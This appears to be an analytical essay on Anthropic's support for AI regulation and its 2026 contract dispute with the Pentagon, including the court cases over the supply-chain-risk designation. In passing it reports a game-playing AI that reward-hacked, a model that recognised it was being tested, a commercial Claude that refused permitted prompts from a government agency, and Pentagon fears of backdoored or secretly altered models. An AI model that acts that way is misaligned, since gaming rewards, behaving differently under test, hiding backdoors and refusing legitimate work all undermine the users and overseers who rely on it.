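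Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is better evidence for Sacks's charge. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law would formalise practices it already followed, and warned that without a law, competition might tempt labs to disclose less. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little and stop its rivals from saving money by being less open. A cynic could call that raising rivals' costs. However, a company that honestly wanted everyone to disclose risks would ask for the same thing, and Anthropic wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did much of this.

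The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is harder to defend. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, which grew out of a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 eight months after it was introduced, though Amodei takes some credit in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for helping to pass it and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic was influential, but California would probably have regulated frontier labs without it.

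### What did Anthropic gain, and what did it spend?

Anthropic spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about four times as much as in 2024. Meta spent more than $20 million in 2025. Anthropic made its largest political payment after Sacks's post, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, investors and executives on the other side had put over $100 million into a rival political fund. In June 2026, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's new proposals on testing models and on job losses.

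Anthropic is now a serious political spender. The spending shows how much it wants the laws, but doesn't establish its motive. Stigler would predict such spending from a company trying to buy regulation, but a company that sincerely wanted safety laws and expected well-funded opposition would also spend this money.

It is difficult to find a financial return to Anthropic from regulation. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). That was more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, and much of the growth came from coding tools. A California disclosure law is an implausible explanation for that growth. Anthropic may gain more from its reputation, since a cautious bank may prefer to buy from the lab that talks most about risk. Anthropic would then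 benefit from its warnings even if they led to no regulation.

The company's position also cost it money. It turned away law-enforcement work, and Amodei said it had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. The chip controls he supports, however, fit both Anthropic's view of national security and its commercial interest, because it faces weaker competition if Chinese labs can't get the best chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, has the opposite commercial interest.

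### Did Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings?

Clark and Amodei were publicly raising concerns about AI long before they co-founded Anthropic. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system found it could score more points by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race, even though it kept crashing and catching fire. They thought this illustrated a general problem, that a system may do what its designers reward rather than what they want. Clark argues in his essay that language models have the same problem today. He and Amodei may be mistaken, but they didn't adopt the belief to sell Claude or influence SB 53, since neither existed in 2016.

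Anthropic also publishes unflattering results about its own products. Clark's evidence about Sonnet 4.5, for example, came from the company's documentation for a model it was trying to sell. Anthropic could have left this evidence out if it only wanted to frighten people about its competitors.

Some of Clark's language goes further than his evidence. He wrote that he was sure AI was "coming to life", and that a self-aware system would "surely" come to think about how it wanted to be designed. Tests showing that a model sometimes recognises its situation don't establish either claim. He added in a preface that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is really self-aware, but most people who saw the quotations on X wouldn't have read the preface. He also told his audience that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures. Sacks could reasonably see a political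 strategy in that, although Clark was urging labs to listen to people and be open with them before a crisis.

*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) notes that Amodei once predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but had more recently called it a multiplier of output. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also softened his message, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The evidence may have changed their minds. If commercial pressure did, it pushed them to sound less alarming, which weakens the claim that fear is Anthropic's business strategy. Amodei still wrote in June 2026 that there was a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses.

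Later events have made some of the warnings look more plausible. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, encouraging labs to let the government test models a month before release. On the available evidence, Anthropic's leaders mostly believed what they said, though Clark said some of it too dramatically.

### A better version of Sacks's case

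Sacks's case doesn't depend on Anthropic lying. He could argue that its leaders sincerely believe AI is too dangerous to leave alone, trust themselves more than their competitors, and ask for more and more control because they are sincere. If so, the 2025 law would matter less than what they asked for next.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block unsafe releases. SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that this went much further than Trump's voluntary order. Anthropic (2026) published the details in a policy framework that month.

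| | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses their role, if any | Compulsory |
| Power to block a release | None | Yes, with several possible designs |
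| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with global revenue and repeat violations |

A new, well-funded lab that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and earns $50 million would have only the light duties under SB 53, even if it trained a frontier model. Anthropic's proposal would give it the full set, including outside evaluators and an extensive security programme. Such a lab is among the most likely to challenge Anthropic, so Sacks has a stronger argument here than he had in 2025.

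A decent reply is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has little revenue. The business groups said roughly this about SB 53. A law that does more to protect challengers may therefore miss a greater number of dangerous models. And because the penalties Anthropic proposed grow with revenue, the biggest labs would face the largest fines.

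The power to block releases is the most worrying part. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese labs went ahead. Delay would probably hurt a young lab with one product more than an established lab with several. Officials could also grant permission to one lab and refuse it to another, much as they can with contracts. Anthropic anticipated this, and its framework would bar the agency from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to risk. One option would also require the agency to go to court before imposing any remedy. Anyone who distrusts the current administration, or the next one, may doubt that these safeguards would be enough.

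Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates. He points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow food-safety rules. But a restaurant doesn't cost hundreds of millions of dollars to open, so the comparison is weak evidence about an industry with only a handful of leading firms.

People outside government have made similar criticisms. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied this in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker thanked someone for correcting him, but still said that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story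 because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

Baker also blamed Amodei for making the public dislike AI, which he said was feeding opposition to data centres. This complaint doesn't depend on the charge of regulatory capture, since an honest warning could also turn people against AI. Amodei answered that people had distrusted technology companies for decades, and that the industry would win them over by curing cancer, not by advertising that it would.

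Huang sells chips, and Baker and Sacks are investors, so they have financial reasons to prefer light regulation. Hoffman's firm had a financial reason to defend Anthropic. These interests don't show who is right, and it would be unfair to count self-interest against only one side.

### What would settle it?

Anthropic's support for SB 53 says little about its motives because the law required so little of the company. A lab already doing what the law required would have supported imposing it on rivals, whether it cared about safety or only wanted an advantage. Internal documents in which executives discussed using safety rules to shut out competitors would be much better evidence for Sacks's accusation, but none appears to have become public.

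Amodei suggested a harder test of Anthropic's good faith in his August 2026 post, where he wrote that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier labs and help smaller competitors. He said it would like to limit the pace of the best models without constraining the labs that are catching up, and acknowledged that this would hurt the leading labs' business. But in the same post he supported testing open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as they approach the frontier, a rule that would begin to restrict challengers just as they became a threat to the leading labs. Anthropic would make a much stronger case for its good faith by backing a binding limit on the most advanced models while it was in the lead, especially if someone else had written the details.

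## How did a contract dispute become a government-wide ban?

Anthropic kept its federal work through the row with Sacks but lost it in February 2026, after refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes that the company's usage policy had always ruled out. The two sides agree on most of what happened, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out that August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

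### Anthropic's standing before the dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security work and supplied through other companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to handle classified documents, so the company trained Claude Gov to work with them.

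The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. The next month, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Lin found no sign in the Pentagon's records that anyone there had identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2, 2026.

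Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the agreement.

In 2025 a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The government's lawyers later emphasized the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result or suspected malice.

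### The two uses Anthropic refused

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for military staff. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the platform opened that December with Google's Gemini, for jobs such as writing documents and doing research. The discussions still became an argument about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

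Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It refused to drop two:

- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a model used this way could pick out a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for this. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians.
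- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about its product's reliability. A model that identified targets correctly 99 per cent of the time would still get about 100 wrong in every 10,000, with nobody there to stop it firing. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer that warns a buyer not to overload a lorry isn't trying to run the buyer's business. The Pentagon could reply that in an emergency the buyer, not the manufacturer, should decide whether to overload the lorry.

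Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mostly about the law. An agency might lawfully hold location records, court filings and social media posts covering millions of people. Its analysts could look closely at only a few of those people, but a model could profile all of them. Anthropic may well be right that legislators didn't foresee this. However, closing a gap in the law is normally up to Congress, and Anthropic has no special expertise in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

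The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, keeping or dropping the restrictions would have made little difference to how it used Claude at the time. But the Pentagon's intentions could change, and neither side wanted the other to have the final say if they did.

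### Hegseth's January memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI contractors in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

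In the same paragraph, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. His demands about how models answer and about contract terms both appear under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models not doing what people intend. Amodei's case for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons rested on that risk. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Meeting that goal depends heavily on the labs' continued cooperation.

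The memo's term would apply to any company selling AI to the Pentagon, not just Anthropic. But it made a compromise harder, because Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, would now have needed an exception to his boss's written order.

### From emails to an ultimatum

Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language in polite emails from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. On January 15 Amodei explained the company's proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, not from "second-guessing" how the Pentagon runs operations. Michael asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

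In public, both sides were less careful. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Unnamed sources told the press about the talks, and Amodei and Michael both mentioned this "noise" in their emails.

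According to Michael, during a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon's software. Lin found that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to how Claude had been used in the operation. Still, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. A commander could reasonably find such a question alarming in the middle of an operation, even if it led to no action.

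Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He didn't say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

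Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. The next day, Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline.

### The four measures

The government then took four steps against Anthropic in about a week. They applied to very different groups of people, though news reports often conflated them.

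| Measure | Date and author | Who was covered | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive to agencies | February 27, Trump, on Truth Social | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology at once, or within six months at agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Secondary boycott | February 27, Hegseth, on X | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic |
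| Supply chain risk designation | March 3, Hegseth | The Pentagon and its contractors, when buying or supplying covered technology | Exclude Anthropic as a contractor and subcontractor |
| Removal order | March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer | All parts of the Pentagon, and its contractors | Remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

In his directive, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the phase-out. He cited no statute. Agencies obeyed quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. State Department officials told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile followed within days. Few of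 these agencies were involved in the dispute over weapons. Lin noted in her March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

**Hegseth's boycott** came a little over an hour after Trump's post. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He called the decision final. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant the order literally. But he never withdrew it, and law firms soon advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

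The formal determination reached Anthropic on March 4 in letters dated the day before. Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, and applied the penalty to every Anthropic product the statutes covered. On March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasoning. Section 4713 normally gives a company 30 days to respond before the decision, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent cases. Anthropic first saw Michael's memo on March 19, after it had sued.

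The removal order put the designation into practice by requiring every part of the Pentagon to take Anthropic's products off its systems and approved supplier lists, and to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts". Anthropic's brief dates the order March 6, while Lin's ruling dates it March 5. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

Suppose a catering company feeds soldiers at an army base and uses Claude to answer emails from its wedding customers. Trump's directive doesn't affect the company, because it applies only to agencies. The designation doesn't stop it using Claude for weddings, because that work isn't part of its military contract. But under Hegseth's boycott, the company has to give up either Claude or its work at the base. A company that writes missile software would have to remove Claude from that work under the designation alone, and the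 boycott would stop it using Claude anywhere else.

In August, Lin ruled that Trump's directive, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

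### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main argument was that voters elect the president, and the president and his appointees direct the armed forces, so "unelected tech executives" should have no veto over what the military does. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche made a similar argument in April. In a post quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, he wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems.

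Michael worried about a veto because he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying, in a meeting on December 4, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations, and Lin read the proposal as an offer to make the limits more flexible. Michael's and Lin's accounts could both be accurate, because allowing exceptions is less strict than a flat ban but would still require an officer in a crisis to call the company for approval.

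The argument from command is a good reason not to sign a contract with such limits, because the Pentagon has to be able to plan for emergencies and Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. It is a weaker reason to punish a supplier that offers to leave. "All lawful uses" also settles less than it appears to, because the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows the military to do, and the public may never see their advice.

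In a related argument, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he is concerned about what happens after the military has come to rely on the product.

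Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In fact, Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model after handing it over, and the government no longer disputes this. Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next model, which matters to a department that wants every new one within 30 days. But buyers usually handle that risk by having several suppliers, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty.

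The Pentagon also distrusted the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A general might reasonably wonder whether a model with those principles would do its best on a lawful surveillance task. Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", with hidden biases or backdoors. The government's lawyers later said Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's own "moral and policy judgments".

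Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test every new version before anyone uses it, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. It also said that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet. This is a good reply to the charge of sabotage, but tests can miss rare behaviour, and a lab can introduce unwanted behaviour by accident. These risks apply to every lab, which weakens the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the difference was a lack of trust in Anthropic. In his memo, Michael attributed that distrust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

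Agreeing to an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed any hidden biases from Anthropic's model, because the clause only changes what the customer is allowed to ask for. The government's lawyers told Lin that they feared secret changes regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and she concluded that signing would not have saved the company. She may have been right, but on February 24 Hegseth had presented signing as the way to avoid the designation. It therefore seems likely that the ultimatum was mainly about control, and that fear of a tampered model became more important once the Pentagon needed to justify a finding of supply chain risk.

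### Why the Defense Production Act threat was odd

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other work. Hegseth's threat to use it implied that Claude was too important for the Pentagon to let Anthropic withhold it, while his other threat implied that it was too dangerous to have in the Pentagon's systems.

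The two positions are logically compatible, since a country can badly need a product and distrust the only firm that makes it. It might then seize control of the supply or pay to develop a replacement. On a generous reading, Hegseth meant that the Pentagon would use Claude only on its own terms.

Hegseth's actions fit a dispute about control much better than a fear of sabotage. If he believed that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, forcing the company to deliver one against its will would have been reckless, because it would have made the supplier angrier and put its product deeper into military systems. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months after the ban. He had a practical reason, since the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude overnight, but he was still accepting a risk that he had called too urgent for the usual notice.

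Michael's emails fit the same pattern. On the morning of March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The company received its designation letters later that day.

### Has the clause spread to civilian agencies?

In the same week as the designation, GSA published the March draft of its AI clause, which also contained the bias rules. According to Pullin and colleagues, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts in its main catalogue, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), and at first gave companies only two weeks to comment.

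The draft went further than the Pentagon's demand because it would have barred an AI system from refusing a request on the basis of its maker's discretionary policies. A lab can accept "all lawful uses" without changing its model, but it might have had to retrain the model or remove its filters to comply with this term. Under the draft, the Centers for Disease Control could have treated each of Claude's refusals in 2025 as a breach of contract.

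Contractors objected strongly, and GSA removed both terms from the June draft. That version limited the government's licence to the work described in each contract and to features the company already sold commercially. Neither Will nor the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA restored the broad licence in the final clause, which is now in force. Companies must now tell the government within seven days if a significant change to a model weakens its safety guardrails.

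The final clause overrides any company policy or terms of service that conflict with it. If GSA had kept the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, the override would have cancelled most usage policies for civilian customers. Without the licence, the clause contains much less that a usage policy could conflict with, so a lab can probably still forbid some lawful uses in a contract with a civilian agency. GSA could try to restore the licence when it turns the clause into a formal regulation, but it would have to invite public comments first.

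## May the government punish a lab for the limits it sets?

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts. The court in San Francisco ruled almost entirely for Anthropic in August, and the court in Washington ruled entirely against it in September. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. They had to decide whether Hegseth had gone further, and whether he was reacting to the limits Anthropic set or to its public defence of them. His motive mattered because the First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, while disagreements over contract terms are an ordinary part of buying and selling.

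### Why there are two cases

Hegseth issued two designations of Anthropic on the same day under different statutes, and a company has to challenge them in different courts. It must challenge a Section 4713 designation within 60 days in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which noted that no other court may review such a decision. Section 3252 has no such rule, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco, its home city, where Judge Lin also heard its claims against Trump's directive and Hegseth's boycott.

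Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry would give attackers a way into military systems. In 2018, Section 4713 gave a similar power to the heads of other agencies. The two laws overlap considerably but define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency |
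| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
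| Notice to the company | The statute doesn't require it beforehand | Before the decision, unless the case is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |

The Pentagon had an easier case to make under Section 4713, which refers to a person who might "manipulate" a system rather than an adversary who might "subvert" it. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is certainly a person but doesn't look much like an adversary. The Pentagon could also more easily argue that a lab "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse some requests than that the lab "subverts" it.

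### When does refusing to buy become retaliation?

Since a 1940 Supreme Court case about steel suppliers, the government has had broad freedom to decide whom it deals with. First Amendment retaliation limits that freedom. Officials may not use their powers to punish someone for protected speech, even if they could lawfully have done the same thing for another reason. The test that Lin applied has four steps:

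1. **Protected speech.** The company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said.
2. **Adverse action.** The government's response must be harsh enough to discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again.
3. **Motive.** The speech must have been a substantial reason for the response, though it need not be the only one.
4. **Same decision.** If the company proves all of this, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. It isn't enough to show that it could have.

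Suppose two labs refuse the same contract clause. One tells only the contracting officer, while the other's chief executive also gives a newspaper interview. If the Pentagon drops both labs but blacklists only the second, the interview is the likely reason. If it blacklists both, it is probably because they refused the clause, and the second lab's retaliation claim probably fails even if officials hated the interview.

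Lin had no such pair of labs to compare. Anthropic had also put its refusal and its criticism in the same public statement, on February 26, so it was hard to tell which had provoked the government.

The government gets more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer. Courts then apply the Pickering test, named after a teacher whose school board fired him for writing a letter to a newspaper. They weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its own operations well. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended the test to contractors in a case about a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised his county's commissioners. If the Pentagon had only cancelled Anthropic's $200 million agreement, this test would probably have applied. But a customer can't normally forbid its other suppliers to deal with a company it dislikes, and the government's lawyers conceded that the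 test doesn't cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

### Conditions and go-betweens

A related doctrine, unconstitutional conditions, stops the government from making people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one they have no right to. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, drew on it in a brief supporting Anthropic, citing a 2013 case in which the government would fund groups fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down this condition. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme.

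This distinction doesn't help Anthropic much with the "all lawful uses" clause, which concerns the product the Pentagon was buying. It would help far more if the Pentagon had demanded that Amodei stop giving interviews. Officials complained about the interviews, but nothing in Lin's account suggests they made silence a term of the contract. Lin instead decided the case on retaliation grounds.

She also relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered insurers leniency on other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them.

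Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that the government hadn't touched Anthropic's speech because the dispute was about business. Hegseth's boycott resembles the case even more closely, because he, like Vullo, tried to cut off a critic by pressuring its business partners. Unlike Vullo, who had legal authority over the insurers, Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

### The injunction of March and the refused stay of April

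On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the government from carrying out the directive, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation until a final decision. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary. She didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch to another supplier by lawful means.

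The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on April 2. It didn't ask for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the injunction during the appeal. Lin later held this against the government, because her order had been in effect for five months and the government hadn't identified any harm from it. The Section 4713 designation weakens her point somewhat, because it still protected the Pentagon's own systems from whatever the government feared.

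Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation too while the case went on. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused but sped up the case, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes at length. They gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to a single company than to the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

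The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* noted that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, while President Joe Biden appointed Lin. But party doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic.

The practical result was a partial ban. MeriTalk reported that contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, but Lin's injunction let Anthropic keep doing business with civilian agencies and with those same contractors on other work.

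### Judge Lin's August judgment

Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the San Francisco case from the written record, according to Parloff, a legal journalist who followed the July hearing for Lawfare. Lin ruled on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On retaliation, the government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin answered that a negotiation can raise questions of great public importance, as the Supreme Court has said about bargaining with public-sector unions. Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should use frontier AI, as well as the wording of one agreement. The government didn't dispute that its response was harsh enough to deter others.

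Lin relied mostly on what officials wrote for evidence of motive. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private emails were polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Emil Michael's risk memo was more direct, listing the company's use of the talks for "public relations" and its hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

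The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. It said the company had campaigned on AI safety for years, and officials acted only when it rejected the clause. Lin wasn't persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and no one there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

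The government's explanation is better than Lin allows. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement. He tied it to the contract term, and it already included cutting Anthropic off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. The government then acted on the day of the deadline. This is roughly what one would expect if it acted because Anthropic refused the term.

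Michael's memo is harder for the government to explain, because he had no need to mention press coverage if the refusal alone was enough. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and it had little evidence from the time. Lin was probably right about the retaliation claim, though it was closer than she made it sound.

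She also found that the government would lose under the Pickering test. Even if the Pentagon really feared a tampered model, that fear couldn't justify banning Claude from agencies with no role in national security, or from contractors' private business. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

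**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the law protects. Damage to a reputation isn't enough on its own, so Anthropic also had to show it had lost a legal right or benefit, a test lawyers call "stigma plus". In the classic 1971 case, a town posted the names of people it considered excessive drinkers, and the law then forbade anyone to sell them alcohol. Lin found that the government had both publicly labeled Anthropic and taken away its right to compete for government work.

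She thought notice would have made a real difference. Michael's fear that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation rested on a mistake the company could have corrected in a letter.

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, such as hiding malicious code in a product, not at open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped two important checks. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time and had more of a stake in the dispute.

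The government's reasons also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably written its reasons to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced, and held that the designation was arbitrary as well as unlawful.

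### What Anthropic lost in San Francisco

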